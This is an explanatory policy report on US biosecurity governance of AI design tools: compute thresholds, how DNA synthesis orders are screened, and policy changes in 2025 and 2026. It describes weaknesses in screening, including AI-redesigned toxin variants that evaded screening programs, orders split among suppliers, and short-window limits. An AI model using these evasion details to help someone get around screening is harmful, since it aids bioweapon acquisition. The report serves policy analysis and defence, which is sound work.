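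Rivera objects that compute is a poor guide to what a biological model can do. He cites ProteinGym, a public set of tests that includes predicting how mutations change a protein. GEMME, a program with only a handful of parameters, came tenth of the 72 models with reported results on one group of these tests, ahead of some much larger protein language models. Epoch AI similarly found in 2026 that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and suggested that compute might matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

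A lower threshold would not solve this. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars. At that rate, a run the size of RFdiffusion's would cost one or two thousand dollars, which an ordinary research grant could cover. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless academic projects, and the government would have to pick out the few important reports.

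It was also unclear how the threshold applied to fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database were fine-tuned, and 58 of those were built on the ESM-2 family. Fine-tuning needs little compute, and the order's interim terms did not specify whether a developer had to add the operations used to train the original model. This would rarely matter for models built on ESM-2, which is below the threshold, but it would matter a great deal for a laboratory that adapted Evo 2.

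The word "primarily" left a further gap. Galactica, a language model for science with 120 billion parameters, used more than 10^23 operations, and its training data included large collections of protein and gene sequences. But most of the data was text, so Epoch AI thinks the lower threshold probably did not apply. A much larger model could also fall outside that threshold. Training with 10^25 operations typically involves around 10 trillion tokens, enough to include all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases. At 300 amino acids each, these would make up only about a fifth of the data. The model could match a specialised protein model and still use only a tenth of the operations needed to reach the general threshold of 10^26.

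Developers seem unlikely to add text to a biological model's training data just to escape the rule, because bringing the share of sequences below half would roughly double the cost of training, and all they would avoid is sending the government a report. The more realistic concern is a model that mixes text and sequences because the mixture is useful.

Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, which complicates any rule in this field. Rivera is mainly concerned about requirements heavier than reporting. Controlling who uses a model takes servers, maintenance and some way to vet users, and academic groups rarely have the money or staff for these. But companies produce a much larger share of the best-known models, so a narrow rule might fall mostly on organisations that can afford it.

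### The alternatives

Rivera would replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, under which a model that could do something dangerous would face extra review. This approach comes closest to measuring the risk itself. His examples, taken from the National Academies, include working out how a pathogen causes disease and reliably generating the genome of a virus that can replicate. But experts do not yet agree on which abilities matter most in design tools, and they lack reliable tests for many of them. Rivera wants federal agencies and outside experts to define the abilities first and keep the definitions current.

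Capability tests also come too late to give officials notice of a planned training run, whereas the order's threshold could in principle have done so. For some abilities, a convincing test would require making what the model designed and trying it in a laboratory, which could create the hazard the regulator wants to avoid.

Another option is to list the types of tool that need oversight. The index's eight categories could be a starting point, and they would include small programs that a compute threshold misses. But developers often adapt tools to new purposes. AlphaFold 2 originally predicted protein structure, and researchers later adapted it to predict which human mutations are harmful. The broader definition in GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also includes platforms that automate laboratory experiments, which have little in common with a protein model.

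A compute threshold can exclude biological models altogether if it is limited to the wrong type of model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also use a threshold of 10^23 operations, but they require that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points out that some biological models exceed the threshold but still appear to fall outside the definition.

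Training data may be the most promising basis for a rule. Developers know before training what data a model will use, so a data test can apply as early as a compute threshold, and it can include small models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed combining data and compute criteria. Its rule would cover models trained on very large quantities of biological data with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations. It would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Evo 2 would have needed about 45 times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations, so for now nearly all the models covered would fall under the sensitive-data test.

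*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data by sensitivity into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 adds data on what viruses do, for those that could cause pandemics in animals, and level 3 adds the same for those likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. The levels are meant to control access to data, but a government could also use them to decide which models to review.

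Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs this kind of functional data because a virus's effects are hard to predict from its genome alone. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail. Several models already predict how well a virus will grow or spread using only its sequence, and if larger models can do this reliably, the framework would need revision. The same data also helps researchers develop vaccines, so Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the restrictions narrow and lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

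The plan concentrates on new data, before it becomes generally available to developers, and would do much less about data they already have. Epoch AI's 2026 database lists 38 models trained on GISAID, an existing collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

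## How does screening of DNA orders work, and what did the 2024 United States framework require?

In synthesis screening, a DNA supplier checks the sequence and the customer for each order, and investigates further if either raises a concern. Because the supplier checks the order regardless of which program produced the design, screening applies even to designs from a program as small as RFdiffusion. The framework that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued on 29 April 2024 directed federal agencies to require scientists with life sciences grants to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders this way.

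### One order, from request to delivery

When a university researcher orders a gene of 1,000 nucleotides, the supplier has to establish who the customer is. HHS's 2010 *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* recommends collecting the customer's name, addresses and employer for every order. The supplier should also check the customer against government lists of people and organisations under sanctions or export bans.

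Software then compares the order with known sequences, usually by a method called Best Match. The software takes a stretch of 200 nucleotides, called a window, and looks for the most similar sequence in a database such as GenBank, the public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. It can then move the window along by one nucleotide and search again, which gives 801 overlapping windows for an order of 1,000 nucleotides. This helps it find a dangerous stretch inside a longer harmless sequence, which a single comparison of the whole order might miss.

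The software also compares the proteins that the DNA could encode. Cells read DNA in groups of three nucleotides, and each group specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Up to six groups can specify the same amino acid, so two quite different DNA sequences may produce the same protein. Reading can start at any of three positions on either of DNA's two strands, so the software translates each window six ways.

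A window counts as a hit if its closest match belongs to a federally controlled agent. The controlled agents are the select agents and toxins and, for foreign orders, the items on the Commerce Control List, which covers exports. If a harmless organism has the same sequence, the window is not a hit. Because only the closest match matters, the supplier does not have to set a similarity threshold. Epstein and colleagues report that some commenters on the draft 2010 guidance wanted to flag every organism above such a threshold. The government declined because specialists would have had far more results to review and nobody had a sound way to choose the threshold.

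A hit does not mean that the customer has done anything wrong, because many people have good reasons to order a flagged sequence, including researchers who study how a pathogen causes disease and laboratories that train staff to detect one. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, a human expert reviews the hit and accepts the order, rejects it, or accepts it subject to further checks on the customer. Those checks are meant to show that the person and the institution are real and have a good reason to want the sequence.

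HHS recommends that when a customer works at a university or company, the supplier contact a biosafety officer, supervisor or laboratory director to confirm the order. If the customer works alone, the supplier should look for past publications and, if there are none, ask for references. The guidance also lists warning signs, such as a customer being evasive about their identity or asking the supplier to mislabel the package.

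If the checks do not resolve the concern, HHS recommends in its 2023 guidance that the supplier refuse the order and strongly encourages it to contact the FBI. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Epstein and colleagues note that firms can find it difficult to contact the FBI because customers expect them to protect confidential work.

The supplier also keeps records, including records of hits it judged harmless. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping them for eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting unlawful possession of a biological agent. The 2023 guidance reduced this to at least three years, and longer if the burden is reasonable.

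Most of this procedure was voluntary before 2024, but some orders already fell under binding law. DNA that can produce an infectious select agent virus is a select agent, so a supplier must register with the government to make it and get approval to transfer it. Suppliers also need a licence to export some pathogen genes.

### False alarms and who pays for them

The genes that do the basic work of keeping a cell alive, called "housekeeping genes", are nearly the same in a dangerous bacterium and its harmless relatives. Software that flagged every resemblance to a select agent would therefore flag many orders for ordinary research. Best Match reduces these false alarms by ignoring sequences that match a harmless organism equally well. Some remain, because a select agent also has harmless sequences that are unique to it. Best Match also flags weakened strains that the government has exempted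 from control, because their DNA is so similar to that of the dangerous strains.

Diggans and Leproust, who both worked for Twist Bioscience, a large American DNA supplier, write in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that interpreting screening hits generally takes someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. They add that commercial software for checking customers also produces many false alarms, which staff must review by hand.

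The cost of screening is fairly fixed while the price of DNA has fallen, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. An hour of a specialist's time costs the same whether the order is worth $100 or $10,000. Large firms can also spread the cost of building a screening system over many more orders. Diggans and Leproust conclude that companies with thin margins or low volumes have a strong economic incentive not to screen.

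In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a fixed list of sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics argued that it would catch fewer dangerous sequences, and the firms withdrew the plan within months. Newer software is also meant to reduce the cost of screening. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, is free and designed to automate screening fully with few false alarms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science also offers free, open-source software. These tools help small suppliers check sequences, but suppliers still have to investigate customers themselves.

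A supplier that skips screening can deliver sooner and charge less. Jason Gammack, who runs the American DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, argues in a 2026 opinion piece, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, that such a supplier may win the order, and he asks Congress to make screening mandatory. His company has an interest in this, since a mandate would impose the same costs on its competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that a badly designed mandate could entrench larger firms, which can bear the cost of compliance more easily. Both concerns are reasonable, and cheap screening tools would ease them.

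### From the 2010 guidance to the 2023 guidance

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a 78-nucleotide fragment of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 nucleotides long, and had it sent to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry. That December a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested requiring federally funded scientists to use suppliers that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it could update guidance more easily than a law.

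Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its screening guidance the following October. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, no other national government had issued such guidance before. The HHS guidance covered only double-stranded DNA and only listed agents. Some commenters on the draft wanted a broader definition of dangerous sequences, but HHS considered that unworkable. The National Academies had just concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease.

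The IGSC updated its protocol in 2017 to include a shared database of regulated pathogens from several countries' lists. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the group covers roughly 80 percent of the industry. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a supplier must prove when it joins that it can screen orders, but the IGSC does not require another test afterwards.

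The guidance of October 2023 was still voluntary but much broader. It covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, and it advised resellers, laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as suppliers. It recommended reducing the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50 within three years. It also recommended that suppliers look beyond the official lists, as soon as practical, and screen for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

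### Who had to follow the 2024 framework

Section 4.4(b) of the 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to make the framework a condition of life sciences funding. Scientists who received this funding would have to buy DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. The requirement applied to suppliers only indirectly. They could ignore the framework, but would lose those customers.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies* lists the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and the departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the funders involved. The order gave agencies 180 days, until late October 2024, to impose the condition. In September, OSTP gave researchers a grace period until April 2025. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent health or security needs after consulting OSTP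 and the FBI.

OSTP (2024) defined suppliers broadly. They included contract research companies, university facilities that make DNA for other laboratories, and "cloud labs", where customers run automated experiments remotely. To comply, a supplier had to:

- declare that it followed the framework;
- screen orders for sequences of concern;
- verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered them;
- report suspicious orders;
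- keep records for at least three years;
- protect its data and its customers' information from hackers.

The declaration, called a self-attestation, was the only proof of compliance. A supplier could post it on a public website or give it to the customer and the funding agency. The September revisions required a signature from someone authorized to speak for the company and an update by 1 January each year. A draft form from CDC, the federal public health agency, would have taken an estimated 20 minutes to complete. A company that signed it promised to announce within 72 hours if it stopped following any of the listed practices.

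### What changed in October 2026

The framework had two stages. The second would begin on 13 October 2026, three years after the HHS guidance.

| | First stage, from April 2025 | Second stage, from 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening window | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to listed agents | Also other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
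| Several short sequences from one customer | No requirement to consider them together | Supplier checks whether they could form a sequence of concern |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer verifies the buyer and tracks the machine | Machine also screens each sequence before making it |

A window of 50 nucleotides encodes only about 16 amino acids. Screening with it can detect much smaller pieces of a pathogen, but short harmless sequences are also more likely to resemble dangerous ones by chance, which causes more false alarms. To limit these, the September revisions let suppliers exempt sequences that come from a listed agent but pose no known risk.

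The wider definition of a sequence of concern was the more ambitious change because it addressed the main weakness of a list, but it was fairly vague. OSTP asked suppliers to "make efforts" to screen for the additional sequences and let them choose the software. It suggested judging a sequence by the evidence that it causes harm, how widely people know what it does, and how easily someone could misuse it. A federal working group was to provide more guidance before the deadline.

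A shared database would make the wider definition easier to apply, but it could also help an attacker. HHS warned in 2023 that a collection of harmful sequences from unregulated organisms would itself be a security risk, and recommended encryption and strict access controls. Diggans and Leproust had argued for publishing such a database, comparing it to the public catalogues of software flaws that help companies defend their systems. They wrote that a list of genes is not a recipe, but conceded that a vaccine is much harder to produce than a software update. That difference favours restricting access, at least to the most dangerous entries.

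### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer lets its users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so the framework placed duties on the machine's manufacturer. From the first stage, the manufacturer had to verify the buyer and the buyer's institution. It also had to confirm that the institution would restrict the machine to legitimate users and keep track of it if it changed hands.

Machines sold before the framework were harder to control. Some run only on chemicals that the manufacturer sells, and the framework required manufacturers to check the buyers of those chemicals too, even if nobody had checked them when they bought the machine. This check would miss anyone whose machine runs on chemicals from other sources.

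From October 2026, manufacturers had to build screening into their machines that met the same standard as suppliers' screening. Under the 2023 guidance, these machines should check every sequence against a current database before making it and report any attempt to tamper with the check.

### How the framework covered AI-designed DNA

The framework placed no duty on AI developers, but it covered AI-designed DNA because suppliers were to check every sequence in the same way, regardless of who or what designed it. This approach depends on the software recognising dangerous designs. Best Match has some advantage here because it reports the closest known sequence even when the resemblance is weak, so an altered version of a listed toxin may still produce a hit. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens with AI-designed sequences.

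A design that resembles nothing in the database is harder to judge. An unfamiliar sequence is not suspicious in itself, since some customers order artificial DNA to store digital data. In 2023, HHS encouraged but did not require suppliers to develop methods for such cases, and suggested software that predicts a protein's structure and function from its sequence. OSTP said progress in predictive modelling could inform later updates.

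### The gaps in 2024

The framework did not apply to purchases made with private money. Read literally, it asked suppliers to screen only purchases made with federal life sciences money, so a supplier could arguably have treated its private customers differently. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that nobody knows how much industrial biotechnology, such as biofuel or perfume work, is federally funded.

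Few large suppliers would have had much reason to stay outside the framework. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, found that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of the country's customers for double-stranded DNA. It predicted that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to screen. But a private buyer who wanted to avoid screening could still look for a supplier that had never signed on. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

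Foreign suppliers had to comply only if they wanted to sell to federally funded American scientists. Many had good reason to, since Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30 to 40 percent of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases. They think rules covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, but the 2024 framework covered only part of that market. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC, but neither China nor India had a national screening policy.

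The framework did not require audits of suppliers or set a penalty for a false declaration, although OSTP said it would explore independent audits. It also did not say what proportion of dangerous sequences a screening system had to detect, so two suppliers could both truthfully declare that they complied and still detect very different proportions of them. NIST was to develop technical standards that might have solved this problem. Diggans and Leproust had recommended regular tests by outside experts, and Twist had already run such a test on its own system.

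Customers can also divide their orders among several suppliers, each of which sees only its own part. IGSC members warn one another about orders that cause serious concern, but an order that looks harmless on its own would not prompt a warning. Companies could detect more by comparing their orders, but those orders contain trade secrets, so Diggans and Leproust proposed that a trusted third party handle the data without seeing complete sequences. The second stage of the framework would have required each supplier to consider together all the orders a customer placed with it, but not those placed with other suppliers. OSTP wrote that cooperation among suppliers might become part of later standards. Before the second stage began, the May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

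## Can screening recognise sequences designed by AI?

Up-to-date screening software can recognise most AI-designed versions of known dangerous proteins. At least one program missed about three-quarters of them before developers updated the software in response to a Microsoft-led study. Nobody has shown that screening can recognise a dangerous protein that resembles nothing in the databases, and no tool built for that purpose is ready for suppliers to use.

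### Why resemblance may not be enough

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. Proteins with quite different sequences can fold into much the same shape, so they may do the same job. A design tool can take a known protein and generate thousands of alternatives that it predicts will fold the same way.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that screening depends partly on the assumption that a dangerous sequence will resemble an entry in a reference database. This assumption is less reliable for a protein that software has entirely rewritten than for a natural pathogen or a lightly altered copy. Sandbrink warned of this weakness in 2023.

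A redesigned toxin is dangerous only if it still works, and many changes to a protein stop it from working. The risk therefore depends on whether AI can change a toxin enough for screening software to miss it without destroying its function.

### The Microsoft study

The best-known test, by a team led by Microsoft, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The team used open-source AI tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, botulinum neurotoxin and proteins that help viruses infect people. It then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants.

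eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one program flagged only about 23 percent of the variants. Most makers of the screening software then issued updates, which raised average detection to 72 percent. Science News, however, reports that the updated programs missed only about 3 percent. The two figures probably describe different groups of variants. The team used predictions of protein shape to pick out the variants most likely to work, and the 3 percent miss rate probably refers to those. The 72 percent detection rate would then be the average for all the variants, including many that would do nothing.

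Even a small share of misses could matter, since an attacker needs only one design that works. But the attacker would have to make and test the designs to find out which ones worked. The Microsoft team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the 76,000 variants would be harmful.

The team told the software's makers about the weakness before publishing it. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes a quiet ten-month effort with the organisations concerned to develop the update.

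### Do the redesigned proteins work?

Scientists at NIST, working with members of the Microsoft team, examined this question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). They found that a variant could be predicted to have the right shape and still lose its activity. The design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept working and escaped detection. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and resources.

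These results make the *Science* study less alarming, because many of the variants that the software missed may have been useless. They are weaker evidence about newer tools. In a revised abstract, Ikonomova and colleagues limited the conclusion to design models in common use in early 2024. The word "reliably" also matters, because a tool that usually fails may occasionally succeed.

### Shorter sequences

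The 2024 framework's planned move to a 50-nucleotide window raised the question of whether software could still recognise a redesigned protein from such a short piece. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, using the four programs from the *Science* study. They cut 5,505 dangerous sequences, most of them AI-designed, and 1,036 harmless ones into pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides. They counted a sequence as detected if the program flagged at least one of its pieces.

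Two of the four programs needed no further changes to do about as well with 50-nucleotide pieces as with whole sequences. A third missed more of the dangerous sequences as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Other versions of the third and fourth programs, some developed in response to the results, performed better.

The study combined misses and false alarms in a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

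MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the program classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. On 50-nucleotide pieces, the programs scored roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program that misclassified 10 percent of each would score 0.8, and one that misclassified 25 percent of each would score 0.5. These percentages are only a rough guide because the study had about five times as many dangerous sequences as harmless ones, but they show that a supplier's choice of software makes a considerable difference.

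The test was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers used only AI-designed variants that at least three of the four programs had already flagged as whole sequences. It therefore shows that the programs can still detect most of these variants from short pieces, but it provides little evidence about the variants that the updated programs had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA. Outsiders who want to check the detailed results must request access, because the data could help an attacker.

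Wittmann and colleagues found that detection fell as the pieces became less similar to the originals. They think current design tools mostly cannot produce working proteins different enough to evade the updated software, but they expect screening by similarity to become less effective as the tools improve.

### NIST's test sets

Suppliers cannot learn much about detection rates from real orders because malicious ones are rare. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to make malicious proteins, according to Science News. Testing a screening program therefore requires an artificial set of sequences whose correct classifications are known. Industry members began work on such a set in 2022, and six organisations built a prototype between March and September 2023, according to *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening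 Test Set*.

NIST later built its own test set. It collected about 10,000 fragments, each 200 nucleotides long, from genes that help regulated bacteria and viruses cause disease, and kept only fragments unique to regulated organisms. It then drew 499 of these at random and mixed them with 500 fragments from harmless organisms. Four developers ran their software on the set without knowing the answers, and NIST ran two more programs itself.

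*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of the six programs detected at least 95 percent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 percent of all fragments correctly. All six agreed with NIST on 923 of the 999 fragments. One or two programs missed each of 43 dangerous fragments, but no fragment was misclassified by a majority.

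Many of the disagreements were about definitions. For example, US guidance does not specify whether the exemption for sequences shared with an unregulated organism depends on a match in the DNA or in the protein it encodes. It also does not precisely define a "housekeeping" gene. Clearer rules could therefore improve consistency even without better software. One program produced more false alarms in an earlier version but improved after its developers joined efforts to agree on which sequences to flag.

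The NIST set contains only natural sequences, so a high score is no evidence that a program can recognise AI designs. Wittmann and colleagues warn that programs that perform well on traditional threats may do worse on heavily engineered ones, and that suppliers have no clear basis for deciding which to prioritise. If a government required only a test like NIST's, suppliers could pass it with software not updated for AI-designed proteins.

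*A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening* notes that the International Organization for Standardization published a standard in 2024 that includes requirements for sequence screening. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would authorise further work on American standards.

### Screening by function

Under function-based screening, software would predict what an ordered sequence does and flag it if that function is dangerous, even if the sequence is unfamiliar. The idea is older than modern design tools. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended exploring a function-based approach to the rules on select agents.

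*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that screening could recognise AI-designed sequences. Only a tiny fraction of possible amino acid chains do anything in a living cell. Even for a simple ability, such as binding to one particular molecule, the fraction may be below one in 100 billion. A working protein has to fold into a stable form and have the right chemical groups in the right places. Abel and colleagues argue that these constraints create patterns that an AI model can learn and recognise in artificial proteins.

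The argument is plausible, but rarity alone does not make working proteins easy to identify. Most laboratory data comes from natural proteins and close variants, so a model may be least accurate for the unfamiliar designs that matter most. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well such predictions generalise.

They propose starting with the narrower problem of ruling out certain harmful functions, since a supplier does not need to know what every protein does. Researchers could train a small model to recognise one type of toxin, and an expert would review any order that the model could not confidently clear. Toxins are the best place to start because scientists have studied them for decades and often understand how their structure causes harm. Proteins that viruses use to enter cells could come next, and functions that depend on complicated interactions with the body,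 such as suppressing an immune response, would come later.

False alarms could become a serious problem as the number of models grows. Suppose a supplier used 20 models, each of which wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless orders. If their errors were independent, about 18 percent of harmless orders would need review. Abel and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of models predicting more general properties might avoid this.

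Function-based screening would need several things that do not yet exist in adequate form:

- **Agreed rules.** Several databases classify harmful functions, but experts have not agreed on which functions should trigger a review.
- **Better data.** Developers need examples of proteins that have a harmful function and proteins that lack it, including artificial ones that somebody has tested.
- **Independent tests.** These should measure how often predictions fail for unfamiliar or deliberately disguised sequences, and how well a model estimates its own uncertainty.
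- **Secure access.** Data on which changes leave a toxin active could help an attacker as much as a supplier.

Abel and colleagues propose keeping the data in secure research institutions. Trusted suppliers would receive the trained models, and other suppliers would send their orders to an online screening service. Abel and colleagues also recommend starting with toxins already described in detail in the scientific literature, since new data on these would give an attacker little extra help.

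*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) finds that current predictive filters cannot reliably flag even known biological threats. It recommends more work on rapid laboratory testing and flexible manufacturing to respond to an attack. The finding is a good reason not to rely on existing filters, but narrower models for specific toxins might still work.

### The missing guidance

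The 2024 framework's wider definition of a sequence of concern was due to take effect on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) wrote in a 2 October commentary for Law360, a legal news service, that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised for making the new standard workable.

Without that guidance, suppliers had to decide for themselves which functions counted and how much evidence of harm was enough. Wittmann and colleagues had reported in July that no function-prediction system was ready for operational use, so suppliers could not buy a ready-made one. The framework's replacement had not yet been issued.

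Ram describes the October change as a shift from resemblance to function, but in practice it might have been smaller. Since the framework referred to sequences already known to cause harm, a supplier could have added those sequences to its database and compared orders with them as before. This would have filled gaps in the official lists but would not have helped the supplier recognise a new design that did the same thing in a different way.

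### Can updates keep pace with design tools?

The published tests offer some evidence that developers can keep updating screening software as design tools improve. The updates after the Microsoft study greatly increased detection, and two of the updated programs also handled much shorter sequences without further changes. The laboratory results also suggest that the design tools of early 2024 had not overtaken the updated software.

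That success depended on well-intentioned researchers finding the weakness first and having ten months to help fix it. An attacker who found another weakness would not report it. Updates also protect only the suppliers that install them, and eWeek's account indicates that not every software maker issued an update.

Developers can also improve a method based on resemblance only up to a point. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that current screening often misses entirely new designs. Abel and colleagues note that AI tools can already produce working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones. Their examples include useful enzymes, and a dangerous protein might be harder to design, but these results make it risky to assume that working proteins will always resemble known ones.

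Better AI could improve both screening and design, because both depend on understanding how a sequence determines function. But designers can make many candidates and discard the failures, whereas a supplier must judge each order from its sequence and what it knows about the customer. Customer checks will therefore remain important, especially for short sequences that reveal little by themselves.

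People who doubt that screening can keep up also want safeguards in the design tools. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a method for screening what a user enters into a protein design tool. This could stop a request based on a known toxin even if the resulting design would no longer resemble that toxin. Like other safeguards on models, it would work best on tools that developers run on their own servers. The Microsoft team used open-source tools, so new restrictions would do little about the vulnerability it found. Updating screening was a more practical remedy.

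Governments could use regular testing to decide when new design tools need restrictions. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their harmless proteins as a benchmark for measuring whether a tool can preserve a protein's activity while avoiding detection. A government would have to run such tests before the developer released the tool openly.

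## What did the United States rescind in 2025, and what replaced it?

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. That ended the main federal requirement that AI developers tell the government about the models they were training, and no binding federal requirement replaced it. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening DNA orders. The policy they issued 18 months later is much stricter, though it still applies only to people and institutions that receive federal research funding.

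### What ended with the 2023 order

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order, which they called an obstacle to innovation. Trump rescinded it in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

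The reporting duty ended when the order was rescinded, because the Commerce Department had apparently never completed its proposed regulation. The immediate loss was small, because companies seem to have answered only the January 2024 survey.

The greater loss was of future information, because the reporting duty ended before many developers had reached the threshold. Neither the AI Action Plan of July 2025 nor the June 2026 order on AI models revived the promised survey of biological models.

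The revocation of the 2023 order left several related measures in place. The AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so the revocation affected neither. Trump put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review but did not immediately cancel the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The DNA screening framework that the order had called for also remained in place.

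### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with people who, he said, had used national security as a pretext for regulation. But the institute had never had the power to regulate, and its testing continued. Lutnick asked CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

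The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the same subjects when it describes CAISI's agreements with major AI developers, under which the centre evaluates models before their release. The new name therefore changed the tone of federal policy more than it changed the work. A developer can still decline to sign an agreement, or sign one and release a model whatever the tests find. Because the agreements are with major developers, they also still do little about the university groups that build many of the biological design tools.

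### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies and does not by itself bind companies. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, including help with CBRN weapons. It also recommended that CAISI work with national security agencies and research institutions to build these tests and keep them current.

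The plan was more forceful on DNA, recommending that every institution with federal science funding be required to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also called for a means of enforcing this, whereas the 2024 framework had relied on suppliers' own declarations. OSTP was to bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share information about fraudulent or malicious customers, because a customer whom one company turns away can otherwise try another.

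The plan also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models but left the decision to them. This limits the value of the testing it also supported, because officials who find a danger can do little about it once the developer has published the model. The plan evidently accepted this risk for the sake of the benefits of open models to research and industry. Screening DNA orders still works when the weights are public, which may be one reason the plan relied on compulsion there.

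### Voluntary access to models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI that deals mainly with cybersecurity. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in a Latham & Watkins briefing, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency and NIST among the agencies responsible.

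*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes a system in which officials are to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to a group of trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that this access comes with protections for the developer's intellectual property and limits on use and disclosure.

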